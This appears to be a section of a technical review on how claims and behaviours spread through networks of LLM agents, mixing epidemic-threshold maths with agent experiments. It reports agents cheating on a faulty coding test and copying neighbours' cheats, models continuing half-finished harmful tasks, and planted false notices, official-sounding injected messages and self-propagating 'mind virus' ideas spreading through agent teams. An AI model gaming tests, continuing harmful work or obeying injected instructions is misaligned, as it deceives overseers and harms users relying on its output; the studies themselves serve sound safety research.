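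An infection can persist and still be rare. For low spreading rates λ (the infection rate divided by the recovery rate), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's formula for the infected share of nodes is 2e^(−1/(mλ)), where m is the number of links each new node adds. With m = 3 and λ = 0.05, the infection survives in about 0.25% of nodes. They thought this explained why the computer viruses of the late 1990s lingered for many months on a tiny fraction of machines.

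The result is often quoted without its conditions, the most important of which is that the network is infinite. *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound* (2014) stresses that any finite network has a threshold above zero. On a Barabási–Albert graph with mean degree 4, ⟨k²⟩ is roughly 6 ln N for N agents, so the formula for R gives a threshold of about β = 0.11 for a thousand agents and 0.05 for a million. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 would take about 10²⁹ agents.

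The threshold falls much faster as the population grows if the exponent is between 2 and 3. At 2.5, a thousandfold increase in agents cuts the threshold by a factor of about ten, if only population size limits the largest degree. Above 3, the threshold settles at a positive value. *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations* shows that the threshold falls toward zero for all exponents above 2 and up to 3, whether or not hubs tend to link to other hubs.

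A third condition applies when links run one way, as many do in agent networks. R is then β⟨k_in k_out⟩/⟨k⟩, where k_in is the number of sources an agent has and k_out is the number of readers. If k_in and k_out are uncorrelated, R is just β⟨k⟩, however large the hubs are. An agent with ten thousand readers therefore raises R only if claims also have a good chance of reaching it.

### Why sparse and dense graphs both stop a threshold cascade

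Under a fractional threshold φ, one adopting neighbour is enough to convert an agent only if 1/k is at least φ, which means that the agent has at most 1/φ neighbours. Watts calls such agents vulnerable. A single seed in a large random graph can't put two adopters next to the same agent early on, so at first only vulnerable agents adopt. The growth condition is therefore the earlier one with β replaced by 1 for vulnerable agents and by 0 for everyone else:

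R = Σ k(k − 1) p_k / ⟨k⟩ > 1, summed over degrees k ≤ 1/φ

At a threshold of 0.18, the limit 1/φ is 5.6, so agents with five neighbours or fewer are vulnerable. On an Erdős–Rényi graph, the sum then simplifies to the mean degree times the probability that a Poisson variable with that mean is at most 3.

| Mean degree | Agents with at most 5 neighbours | R at a threshold of 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | nearly all | 0.50 |
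| 1 | nearly all | 0.98 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.71 |
| 3 | 92% | 1.94 |
| 4 | 79% | 1.73 |
| 6 | 45% | 0.91 |
| 8 | 19% | 0.34 |

R exceeds 1 when the mean degree is between about 1.02 and 5.76. Below that range, almost every agent would adopt after one neighbour did, but the graph consists of small disconnected pieces, so the claim can't spread far. Above it, the claim can reach everyone, but most agents have so many neighbours that one adopter isn't enough to make them adopt. In Watts's simulations of 1,000-agent graphs, the range was 1.05 to 6.14, which differs slightly from the formula's result because the graphs are finite.

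Near the lower edge, cascades come in all sizes, with larger ones steadily rarer. Near the upper edge, nearly every cascade stops after a few agents, but the rare exceptions reach almost the whole population. At a mean degree of 6.14, Watts saw one such large cascade in 1,000 trials. The size of these cascades is surprising because few agents near the upper edge are vulnerable. Watts tentatively suggests that once the connected group of vulnerable agents has adopted, many of the others see several adopters at once and follow. Such a population could look stable through hundreds of seeds, with no medium-sized cascades to warn that a large one is possible.

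At a threshold of 0.18, hubs lower R, which is the opposite of their earlier effect. Among the three graphs with mean degree 4, R is 3 for the regular graph, 1.73 for the Erdős–Rényi graph and 1.43 for the graph with hubs, because the hubs are too hard to convert. Watts similarly found that power-law graphs are less vulnerable to random seeds than Erdős–Rényi graphs of equal mean degree. But the order reverses at a threshold of 0.3, where only agents with three neighbours or fewer are vulnerable. R is then 0 for the regular graph, 0.37 for the Erdős–Rényi graph and still 1.43 for the graph with hubs.

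Differences between agents' thresholds, however, make large cascades more likely in Watts's model. An agent with a low threshold can be vulnerable even when it has many neighbours, so it can pass the claim on to more of them than an agent that is vulnerable only because it has few. In a directed graph, an agent's vulnerability depends on how many sources it has and not on how many readers, according to *Impact of directionality and correlation on contagion*. An agent that reads three others and has thousands of readers is therefore easy to convert and then very effective at spreading the claim.

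Watts's condition also applies only to a single seed. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* notes that with enough seeds, large cascades occur whatever the threshold. This happens because agents see several adopters from the start.

Language models fit neither extreme, but Newman's method also lets the probability of adopting depend on the receiving agent's degree. On a random regular graph of degree 3, each adopter has two neighbours left to expose, so R from single exposures is twice the probability that an agent shares when one of its three neighbours has shared. The responses that Baumann and Starnini measured for mistral:7b give an R of 1.64 for the post on gun rights and at most 0.46 for the other three posts.

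### A growth criterion for agent teams

Agent teams are small, and their members exchange messages over several rounds, so an agent that ignores a claim once may still pick it up later. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this with one equation per agent. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i holds a false claim in round t, and let aᵢⱼ be 1 if agent i reads agent j and 0 otherwise. Then

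sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) [1 − Πⱼ (1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))]

An agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ per round, for instance because it notices the mistake. An agent that doesn't hold it follows the independent-exposure rule, with β now a probability per round. An adopter that never drops the claim will eventually convert a neighbour that keeps reading it, even if β is small.

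At the start all the sᵢ are close to zero, which allows two simplifications. The factor 1 − sᵢ is close to 1, and the term in square brackets is close to β Σⱼ aᵢⱼ sⱼ, because simultaneous successes are rare. With the aᵢⱼ collected in a matrix A and the sᵢ in a list s, the equation becomes

s(t + 1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t)

where I is the identity matrix. Repeated multiplication by a matrix is eventually dominated by its largest eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue of A in absolute value is its spectral radius, ρ(A), so each round multiplies the adoption probabilities by about 1 − δ + βρ(A) in the long run. They grow if βρ(A) > δ.

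The spectral radius is the factor by which the number of routes through the graph increases with each extra step, including routes that revisit an agent. According to *Epidemics models in Networks* (2025), it is k for a connected graph in which every agent has k neighbours, and √m for a star with m outer agents. In the five-agent teams that Xie and colleagues tested, the spectral radius is therefore 4 for the complete graph and 2 for the star.

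To calibrate the model, they planted a random codeword in one agent of each team and counted another agent as an adopter once its output contained the exact codeword. They ran 20 trials of five rounds for each arrangement, then searched for the β and δ that best reproduced the average adoption curve.

| Five-agent graph | Spectral radius | Fitted β | Fitted δ | βρ(A) | Final adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
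| Star with two-way links | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Complete graph | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98.2% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92.0% |
| Chain with random return links | between 0 and 1.73 | 0.85 | 0.020 | between 0 and 1.47 | 82.3% |

The fitted curves are usually within a few percentage points of the observed ones, but this is a weak test because each fit adjusts two parameters to match four averages. Each fit also starts every agent at the same adoption probability, so it doesn't use the seed's position. When Xie and colleagues fitted the same model to logs of realistic attacks, the typical error rose to about 17 percentage points.

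The fitted β varies with the graph, which is a problem for the model because β is supposed to describe how readily an agent takes up a claim from one source, with the graph accounted for separately in A. With the same kind of meaningless codeword, β ranges from 0.37 in the complete graph to 0.92 in the chain. Perhaps an agent that reads four others pays less attention to each, or perhaps several exposures in one round raise the chance of uptake less than independent exposures would. In either case, β measured on one graph may not carry over to another.

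### Cascades in six agent frameworks

Xie and colleagues also planted a more natural error in teams built with six widely used frameworks. As the seed, they put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in one agent's standing instructions. The teams had three or four agents each, including some assigned to review the others' work. An agent that mentioned the notice only to reject it didn't count as an adopter.

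The error reached every agent in every run in five of the frameworks: MetaGPT, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and CAMEL. In the sixth, LangChain, final adoption averaged 89.2% but varied widely between runs. How fast the error spread depended on the network structure. In the two chains, MetaGPT and LangChain, adoption rose one step at a time. In the two stars, LangGraph and CrewAI, it jumped once the central agent had adopted the error. In AutoGen and CAMEL, where all agents read a shared conversation, the error reached nearly every agent within three steps.

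These are very small teams, and a notice in an agent's own instructions carries more authority than a remark from a colleague. A plain false claim inserted as an ordinary message instead rarely affected the team's final output. The highest rate was 46.7% of runs, with MetaGPT on mathematics problems. Messages written to sound official succeeded in 85–100% of runs in every framework except CrewAI, where the rate was 32–52%. CrewAI and LangGraph both use star networks, so the graph alone can't explain the difference.

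### What the criterion misses in a one-way chain

The one-way chain fails the criterion because its spectral radius is 0, which makes βρ(A) 0, less than the fitted δ of 0.005. The model therefore predicts that the claim cannot grow, but 92% of the agents adopted it. LangChain and MetaGPT also pass work strictly forward, so their spectral radius is 0 too, yet adoption reached 89.2% in LangChain and 100% in MetaGPT.

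The algebra is correct, but the criterion describes growth that continues round after round. Such growth requires loops, which let a claim return to agents that have dropped it and spread from them again. In a graph without loops, every route ends. Powers of A count the routes of each length, so once the length exceeds that of the longest route, the power is zero and the growth stops. The claim may already have reached everyone by then.

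How far a claim travels along a chain depends on how reliably each agent passes it to the next. If each pass succeeds with probability q, the expected share of adopters among five agents is (1 + q + q² + q³ + q⁴)/5, which equals 92% when q is about 0.96. With the same q, a claim on an endless chain would reach about 24 agents on average before it died out. That is a small number in a population of thousands, but far more than most pipelines contain.

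Branching makes the gap larger. Suppose one agent has ten readers, each of those has ten, and each of those has ten more, with every link pointing downwards. The graph has 1,111 agents and a spectral radius of 0, and a claim that always passes from source to reader converts all of them in three steps. *The connection between non-normality and trophic coherence in directed graphs* (2024) describes the general pattern, in which something can spread through most of a system with few loops and then disappear. The disappearance is good news if the thing spreading is a disease, but in a team of agents that writes software or a report, one pass is enough to put an error into the finished product.

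Many agent networks consist largely of one-way links, so this affects more than a few cases. Li, Wang and Van Mieghem (2013) showed in *Epidemic threshold in directed networks* that the spectral radius falls as more links become one-way. Replacing two-way exchanges with a pipeline will therefore make a network look safer by this criterion, whether or not errors reach fewer agents.

The criterion can also err in the other direction. It assumes that the states of neighbouring agents are independent, but an agent's neighbours are more likely to hold a claim if the agent does. The true threshold for lasting spread can therefore be higher than the criterion suggests, but never lower. For example, *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* shows that outbreaks on a ring stay small even when the corresponding criterion predicts growth. If each agent passes a claim to each neighbour with a total probability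 of 0.7, that criterion predicts growth because 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 is greater than 1. But the claim can only move outwards from the seed in two directions, and it reaches fewer than six agents on average, including the seed.

Five rounds may also be too few for growth to show. In tests of a message-checking layer for two frameworks, Xie and colleagues found that βρ(A) was still above δ, while final adoption was between 4% and 18%. They call the criterion a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk. For a small team, the probability that a claim survives each hand-over along the routes that actually exist is probably more informative.

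### How spread changes from one hop to the next

Measuring that probability takes care, because a claim that passes easily from its first holder to a second agent may not reach a third. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that include a drive to convert others. In one setting, agents met in pairs and exchanged messages, then lost their conversation history and kept only their own files. At each hop, the researchers ran a fixed number of meetings between agents that had just adopted the idea and agents that had never seen it. The share of successful meetings estimates p, the probability of passing the idea on.

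If p stays the same from hop to hop, spread grows when each adopter meets more than 1/p new agents. This is the condition R > 1 again, with β = p and the number of new agents in place of the number of remaining neighbours. The first holders converted 61% of the agents they met. Later adopters' conversion rates depended on how they had stored the idea between sessions. The rate was 55% for 88% of them and 17% for the rest. Later adopters therefore averaged about 50%, so meeting roughly two new agents each would be enough.

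For the ideas that spread best, the rate dropped slightly at the second hop and then stayed nearly constant. Some ideas lost much of their original message as agents rephrased them, but agents passed them on just as often. Such a cascade can be large even though few agents end up holding the original claim.

How well an idea spreads from its first holder can be a poor guide to whether other agents will pass it on. In a second setting, a team of six coding agents, ideas often spread well when the first holder could message everyone, but adoption was low when it could reach only one agent, which could then reach the rest. The researchers had selected these ideas for their success in the fully connected team, where the first holder could do most of the converting itself.

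All these rates come from ideas that an automated search had optimized for spreading, and they depend heavily on the agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't pass on any of the optimized ideas that asked for a specific action, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning in an agent's instructions prevented nearly all spread. In a mixed population, the immune agents lower p for everyone else. If half of the agents are immune and the others convert at 50%, each adopter has to meet four agents instead of two to convert one on average. In a simulated social feed, where each idea competed with unrelated posts, the search found no idea that spread through posts alone. Papadopoulos and colleagues also searched real activity on Moltbook and found several attempts to spread such ideas, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

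*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes what an operator would have to measure to calculate R for a deployed system. When all agents are alike, R is the number of agents a misbehaving agent hands its work to before someone corrects or isolates it, multiplied by the probability that each recipient continues the misbehaviour. When there are several kinds of agent, these products form a matrix with an entry for each pair of kinds, and R is the matrix's spectral radius.

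Wu and colleagues estimated something close to the second factor by giving four models a half-finished harmful task and telling them to continue. The models carried out the harmful action in 40–95% of cases, compared with 0–5% on normal tasks. If recipients passed the behaviour on as often as they carried it out, R would exceed 1 once each misbehaving agent handed its work to more than 1.1 to 2.5 others on average, depending on the rate. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether recipients would pass it on, and they have no measurements of how many hand-overs occur in a real deployment or how quickly agents recover.

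## Cascades on random, small-world and scale-free graphs

In a clustered graph, an agent's neighbours are often neighbours of one another, so many of an adopter's messages go to agents that have already heard the claim. Clustering therefore slows simple contagion, in which one exposure is enough for an agent to adopt and repeats have no further effect. It can help complex contagion, in which an agent waits for a second neighbour to adopt, because a repeated message can supply that second exposure.

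### One exposure or two on a ring of 1,000

Suppose one agent, the seed, starts spreading a claim, and a single exposure always converts. In a ring of 1,000 agents, each linked to the two nearest agents on either side, the claim spreads two places in each direction per round, so it takes about 250 rounds to reach everyone. On a random graph of the same size where every agent also has four neighbours, few exposures overlap at first, so the seed converts 4 agents, which convert 12, which convert 36. About three quarters of the population has adopted the claim after six rounds, and about 99% after seven.

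Now suppose that an agent adopts only once two of its neighbours have, and that two adjacent agents start with the claim. On the ring, the agents on either side of the pair are neighbours of both, so they adopt in the first round. The next agent out on each side then has two neighbours that have adopted, and the claim keeps spreading by two agents per round until it fills the ring after about 500 rounds. On the random graph, the starting pair shares a neighbour less than 1% of the time, so in almost every run nobody else adopts.

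A small-world graph with 10% of its edges rewired behaves like the random graph for both kinds of contagion. With simple contagion, the average agent is about 9 steps from the seed, compared with 125 on the ring. With complex contagion, the next agent along adopts only if it has kept both its links to the stretch of adopters. Each link survives the rewiring with probability 0.9, so the stretch gains another agent at each end with probability 0.81 and stops at about ten agents on average. The rewired links rarely help, because each one gives a distant agent only one exposure.

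| 1,000 agents, four neighbours on average | One exposure is enough, one seed | Two adopting neighbours needed, two adjacent seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ring lattice | everyone after about 250 rounds | everyone after about 500 rounds |
| Small-world, 10% rewired | average agent after about 9 rounds | stops at about 10 agents |
| Random regular | nearly everyone after 7 rounds | usually no further adopters |

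### How wide a shortcut has to be

Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, explain this difference by the number of links between two neighbourhoods, or the width of the connection. A simple contagion can jump across the ring on one link. A contagion that needs two adopting neighbours needs three links. Two convert a first agent on the far side, and the third helps convert a second agent that already has the first as a neighbour. Those two agents can then convert the agents around them. With a threshold of *a* neighbours, the jump takes *a* + (*a* − 1) + … + 1 = *a*(*a* + 1)/2 links.

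Random rewiring hardly ever produces such a shortcut. Even on a ring of 16 agents, three rewired links have almost no chance of all joining the same two neighbourhoods, and removing three links almost certainly blocks the spread along the ring.

A complex contagion can survive more rewiring when agents have more neighbours. On a ring where each agent has z neighbours, the widest connection between adjacent neighbourhoods has z(z + 2)/8 links. With four neighbours that is 3, exactly what a threshold of two requires, so the first rewired link breaks the local route. With ten neighbours it is 15, which is 12 more than required. Some rewiring can then speed up the contagion by adding shortcuts while the local route stays intact, but beyond some point it stops the contagion. Centola and Macy add that two-dimensional lattices are less fragile than a ring because they offer detours around missing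 links.

In their definition, complex contagion depends on how many sources an agent hears from, not how many messages it receives. An agent that reads the same claim five times from one colleague has had five exposures but only one source. This matters for agents that keep their teammates' earlier messages in view, since rereading a message doesn't provide the independent support that a second colleague would.

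Centola and Macy's analysis of the ring also assumes strict thresholds, so an agent with one adopting neighbour never adopts. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) lets agents sometimes adopt below their threshold and reaches the opposite practical conclusion, that anyone who wants more spread should encourage long links rather than links that close triangles. Suppose that, on the small-world graph above, an agent with one adopting neighbour has a 5% chance of adopting each round. A break in the ring then delays the spread by at most 20 rounds on average instead of stopping it, and long links start new stretches of adopters elsewhere.

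Language models are noisy in this sense because their chance of adopting rises gradually with the number of adopting neighbours. Whether the noise can get a cascade past a break depends on how often an agent reconsiders. An agent that rereads a shared file every hour gets many chances to adopt on weak evidence, while one that decides only once per new exposure gets a single chance each time.

### Clustered and random networks of people

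In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) tested how clustering affects the spread of behaviour among 1,528 members of an online health community. The behaviour was registering for a health forum that only participants knew about. Each participant had six or eight anonymous "health buddies". When a participant registered, all their buddies received a message inviting them to register too.

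Centola ran six trials, each comparing a matched pair of networks with between 98 and 144 members. One was a clustered lattice, and the other was a random network made by rewiring the lattice while keeping everyone's number of contacts the same. Centola randomly assigned participants to one of the two networks and started each cascade from one randomly chosen node. After three weeks, the behaviour had reached an average of 53.77% of members in the clustered networks and 38.26% in the random ones. It also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks.

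A second message made people significantly more likely to register, and a third added a smaller increase. A fourth had no detectable effect, though few people received that many.

Every cascade started from a single seed, so none could have begun if participants strictly required two adopting neighbours. Some participants must have registered after one message. Clustering still helped despite these noisy thresholds, so noise doesn't always favour long links. Long links may have an advantage only when thresholds are noisier than these participants' were, or when networks are larger and shortcuts save more steps.

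### Tipping seeds on random and scale-free graphs

The most complete comparison for language-model agents is Baumann and Starnini's full simulations, which put a mistral:7b agent at every node of a 1,000-agent graph. They used Erdős–Rényi graphs with mean degrees of 2 and 5, and Barabási–Albert graphs in which each new agent links to three existing ones, for a mean degree of about 6. At the start of each run, a randomly chosen fraction of the agents, the seeds, had already shared a post. Each of the other agents decided whether to share it whenever another of its contacts had, and the run ended when a round produced no new sharers. They ran 100 cascades at each of 12 seed fractions for nearly every combination of graph and post.

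The tipping seed is the smallest seed fraction from which a cascade reaches at least half of the agents. The values below come from a theory whose predictions closely match the simulations.

| Post | Erdős–Rényi, mean degree 2 | Erdős–Rényi, mean degree 5 | Barabási–Albert, mean degree about 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour of limiting migration | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| In favour of stopping migration | above 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
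| In favour of defunding the police | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| In favour of a right to own guns | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

For three of the posts, the Barabási–Albert graph tips most easily and the sparse Erdős–Rényi graph least easily. The sparse graph is harder to tip partly because, at a mean degree of 2, about a fifth of its agents lie outside the main connected group. A cascade in that group can't reach them, however agents respond.

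The post about guns spreads more easily on the sparse Erdős–Rényi graph than on the denser one, the reverse of the order for the other posts. An agent with only two or three contacts usually shares this post after one of them has, and most agents on the sparse graph have few contacts. By the growth condition for single exposures, each new sharer there triggers 0.79 more on average, compared with 0.03 to 0.33 for the other posts. A chain of single exposures therefore adds up to about five sharers before it dies out, so a few seeds are enough for chains to meet and expose agents to a second sharer. On the denser graph, agents have more contacts and need to see more of them share first. In the simulations with language models, the gun post tipped the sparse graph at a seed of about 3% instead of the predicted 1.6%. The theory describes a very large graph, while in a population of 1,000, some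 runs near the tipping point take off and others fail.

Hubs probably help cascades spread because they have low threshold fractions. When a random 10% of the population has shared a post, an agent with 152 contacts sees about 15 sharers straight away, roughly the number it needs to share the post itself. It then exposes all 152 contacts to the post. An agent with five contacts usually sees one sharer or none.

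The extra links in the Barabási–Albert graph may also help lower the tipping seed, since its agents have about one more neighbour on average than those in the denser Erdős–Rényi graph. For the post about limiting migration, raising the mean degree from 2 to 5 lowers the tipping seed by 11.2 percentage points, or 3.7 per added neighbour. The further drop on the Barabási–Albert graph is 4.1 points, so one more neighbour might explain most of it. For the post about the police, the same rough calculation gives 1.7 points per neighbour against a drop of 3.6, which leaves about half of the drop to be explained by the hubs.

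Scale-free networks can also spread correct information. In *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (2025), where agents held different pieces of context, power-law networks and agents with more computing power were among the most effective at spreading factual consistency.

### Predicting the cascade from one agent's answers

The theory behind the table needs only the graph's degrees and the measured responses of a single agent. Let s be the seed fraction and q the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that has shared. An agent at the end of the link has shared if it was a seed, or if enough of its other neighbours have shared to convert it:

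q = s + (1 − s) Σₖ (k pₖ/⟨k⟩) A(k, q)

As before, k pₖ/⟨k⟩ is the chance that a link leads to an agent with k neighbours. A(k, q) is the probability that such an agent shares when each of its other k − 1 neighbours has shared with probability q. We find q by starting at zero, substituting it into the right-hand side to get a larger q, and repeating until q stops growing.

The rule of two adopting neighbours gives a case simple enough to do by hand. On a random graph where everyone has four neighbours, an agent reached along a link adopts if at least two of its other three neighbours have, so the equation becomes

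q = s + (1 − s)(3q² − 2q³)

With 10% of agents seeded, q settles at 1/6 and the cascade stops at 22% of the population. With 12% seeded, q rises to 1 and everyone adopts. The cascade changes from partial to complete when the seeded fraction passes exactly 1/9, or about 11%.

The ring of 1,000 agents needs far fewer seeds than the random graph. Any two seeds within four places of each other start a cascade that fills the whole ring, and 20 randomly placed seeds include such a pair in about 78% of runs, so seeding 2% of agents is usually enough. The equation gives the same answer for both graphs, which have the same degrees, but it assumes few short loops and can't be used for clustered networks without changes.

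Baumann and Starnini's graphs nearly satisfy that assumption. For A, they used the measured probability that an agent has shared after seeing its contacts share one by one. The predicted cascades matched those in the language-model populations on all three graphs, except that the posts about defunding the police and limiting migration spread slightly earlier than predicted. They point out that close agreement should be expected, because the agents have no memory and see only the post and the two counts. The agreement shows that the measurement captured everything these agents respond to, but agents that read one another's arguments would need a richer measurement.

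The prediction fails when every agent is given the same response curve, whatever its degree. Baumann and Starnini averaged the measured curves over all the degrees that occur in a graph, counting each degree once however many agents have it. On the Barabási–Albert graph, 71% of agents have three to five contacts. But 147 different degrees occur, and those of 10 or more carry 94% of the weight in the average, even though only 11% of agents have them. The averaged curve is therefore close to a hub's. For the post about limiting migration, it passes a 50% chance of sharing when 20% of an agent's contacts have shared, whereas agents with three to five contacts need 37% to 46%. The predicted tipping seed falls to 1% or less for every post, although the correct values are between 4% and 13%.

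On the sparse graph, averaging instead underestimates how often agents share the gun post. When a third of an agent's contacts have shared it, the averaged probability of sharing is 0.45, but the probability for an agent with three contacts is 0.82, so averaging fails to predict the large cascade.

Testing an agent in one large group is even worse. Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the response measured with 155 contacts. When they applied it to the fraction of sharers, every graph tipped from a seed of 0.5%, but when they applied it to the number of sharers, hardly anything spread beyond the seeds. Anyone who measures agents in a single group chat and then deploys them on a network could therefore overestimate or underestimate how far things will spread.

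Baumann and Starnini separated the effect of uneven degrees from that of density by rewiring a regular graph of mean degree 7 step by step, keeping the number of links fixed. The averaging error was zero on the regular graph and grew as the degrees became more unequal, until the predicted cascade size was off by an average of 17 to 30 percentage points, depending on the post. A correction factor based on the graph alone would not fix this, because two posts with equally strong degree effects can have errors that differ by a factor of about two.

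### Cheating on a lattice and on a reshuffled copy

Vaid ran the closest AI-agent equivalent of Centola's experiment, using 12 networks of 256 agents each. Every agent ran gpt-5.6-luna and had six neighbours. In the clustered networks, the agents sat on a 16-by-16 triangular lattice that wraps around at the edges, so 6 of the 15 possible links among an agent's neighbours existed. In the random networks, Vaid reshuffled the links, so an agent's neighbours were seldom linked to each other.

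One planted agent cheated on the faulty test in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code that failed it. Each live agent could read its six neighbours' code from the previous round, with no label showing whether the system had accepted it. The planted honest agents stayed silent in some networks and posted warnings in others.

When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters on the first programming problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the task mattered far more than the graph. Overall, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those with none.

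The planted agent had only six neighbours in each network, about 3% of the live agents, so most of the 11% that cheated must have started for another reason. One possible reason is that they saw honest agents fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none cheated when the record was empty.

At the end, 34% of agents in the random networks had cheated, compared with 26% in the clustered ones. Simple contagion predicts more cheating in random networks, and seeing one cheat is often enough to make a gpt-5.6-luna agent cheat too. But Vaid notes that the design had little power to detect this difference. The reported numbers of agents imply that the 30% comes from four networks, so the comparison is probably between two networks of each kind. Agents in the same network influence one another, so hundreds of agents in two networks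 are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent agents would be.

The spontaneous cheaters also made cheating spread more similarly on the two kinds of network, because a graph's path lengths matter most when a behaviour has a single origin. In four rounds, cheating that starts with one agent can reach at most 60 others on this lattice, but nearly everyone on the random graph. When it starts in many places at once, most agents on the lattice are already close to a cheater, so shortcuts save little time.

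### False claims on six kinds of graph

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared more kinds of graph than the other studies did: complete, path (a chain), star, Barabási–Albert, Watts–Strogatz and Erdős–Rényi. GPT-4.1-mini agents had to agree on meeting times while some adversaries among them repeatedly told the others that one particular agent was away all week.

On most of the graphs, belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of adversaries, with no sign of a tipping point at which a few more would suddenly make it spread everywhere. This is probably because the adversaries kept repeating the claim themselves, so much of its spread came from direct exposure to more sources rather than from agents passing it along a chain. Nakamura and colleagues interpret the result as an effect of volume on agents' beliefs. The quality of the final schedule suffered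 less than the rise in belief would suggest.

The shape of the graph mattered more when each adversary lied about a different agent. The false claims did more damage to the schedule, but belief in them often stayed low on the complete and star graphs. Any two agents in these graphs are at most two steps apart, and Nakamura and colleagues think this let honest agents check a claim with others and reject it. Short paths can bring an agent contradictory information when the lies differ, rather than the several agreeing sources it gets when all the adversaries repeat the same lie.

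The experiment used five random seeds, and its graphs differ in number of links as well as in shape. With ten agents, for example, a complete graph has 45 links, while a path or a star has 9. The experiment can therefore show that the pattern of communication affects belief, but not whether clustering, hubs or the number of links is responsible.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

An experiment can attribute a difference in cascades to the shape of the graph only if it keeps the number of agents, the mean degree, the choice of seeds, the message and the model the same. Mean degree is the easiest of these to change by accident. Centola and Macy rewired links instead of adding them because added links would have raised the mean degree as well as making the network more random.

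The choice of seeds can reverse a result. On the ring where agents need two adopting neighbours, two adjacent seeds convert everyone. Two seeds placed at random convert nobody unless they lie within four places of each other, which happens less than 1% of the time. An experimenter who placed the two seeds at random would conclude that the claim spreads equally poorly on the ring and the random graph.

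The measured size of a cascade also depends on how long the run lasts. If one exposure is enough, every agent eventually adopts on both the ring and the random graph. After seven rounds, however, the claim has reached 29 agents on the ring and about 990 on the random graph, so stopping then would make a difference in speed look like a difference in final size.

Centola's experiment meets the conditions best, because the two networks in each pair had the same size and degrees, and participants were randomly assigned to them. Vaid's networks also match in size, degree, task and model, but spontaneous cheating added unplanned seeds, and there were few networks to compare. Baumann and Starnini kept the size, model and seed rule fixed and compared each post with itself. Their denser Erdős–Rényi and Barabási–Albert graphs differ by one neighbour per agent, and the sparse graph shows the effect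 of density more than of shape. Nakamura and colleagues used the same kind of false claim and the same model throughout, but compared graphs with very different numbers of links.

Even a well-matched comparison covers only one kind of message and agent. In *Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents* (2026), agents passed on news of peaceful events more readily than news of violent ones, and groups with open or extraverted personalities spread much more news than others. Changing the message alone might change which graph spreads it best, as with Baumann and Starnini's gun post.

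Small-world graphs have the least evidence. Nakamura and colleagues include them but vary the number of adversaries, not the amount of rewiring. Vaid's lattice and its reshuffled copy are the two extremes of the rewiring process that produces small-world graphs. Between those extremes, Centola and Macy expect a little rewiring to speed up a complex contagion and more to stop it. Testing this with agents would require graphs with the same degrees and increasing shares of rewired links, with many separate networks at each share.

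## How topology affects whether and how fast agents agree

Agreement differs from a cascade because several options compete and agents can switch back and forth between them. The graph can therefore affect whether a population settles on one option, which one, and how quickly.

### The naming game

Much of the evidence comes from the naming game, in which agents earn points by choosing the same word as a partner. Passaro and colleagues use a version with two words, such as "tall" and "short". Every agent starts with an empty memory, and the game repeats these steps:

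1. The simulation picks an edge at random, and the two agents on it each choose a word without seeing the other's choice.
2. If the words match, both agents gain points. If the words differ, both lose a smaller number of points.
3. Both agents store the two words in their memories, which hold the last five interactions and drop the oldest one when full.

Agents get no reward for population-wide agreement and see only one partner's choice at a time. An agent that has recently heard only "tall" will usually say "tall" too, but a few partners who say "short" can change that.

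Passaro and colleagues drew each agent's choices from tables of probabilities instead of querying a language model every time. The probabilities came from Flint and colleagues, who had measured how likely each of four models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) was to pick either of two words in each possible state of an agent's memory. Each interaction has four possible outcomes, so a memory of up to five interactions has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible states. Using the tables let Passaro and colleagues simulate 1,000 to 100,000 agents with eleven word pairs and repeat most conditions 1,000 times. The tables contain nothing about the graph, so an agent with 100 neighbours follows the same rule as an agent with four. Any difference between graphs must therefore come from who meets whom, and how often.

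### Fewer partners usually slow agreement

Agents running QwQ, GPT-4o and Phi-4 reached consensus fastest on the complete graph, followed by the power-law graph with pronounced hubs, the power-law graph with links spread nearly evenly, and the random regular graph with four neighbours per agent. This order held at every population size and under both rules for choosing who interacts.

The graph with hubs came second, but it is also denser than the other power-law graph (8.64 neighbours per agent against 4.76), so its rank doesn't show that hubs speed up agreement. Passaro and colleagues tested density separately by adding neighbours to the random regular graph, which has no hubs. With four neighbours each, QwQ agents took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree as on the complete graph, depending on the word pair. With 16 neighbours they took at most 1.8 times as long, and with 256 at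 most 1.05 times. Density alone can therefore speed up agreement a lot, and much of that gain comes in the range where the two power-law graphs differ. Isolating the effect of hubs would require comparing the graph that has them with a random regular graph of eight or nine neighbours per agent, but Passaro and colleagues compared their regular graphs only with the complete graph.

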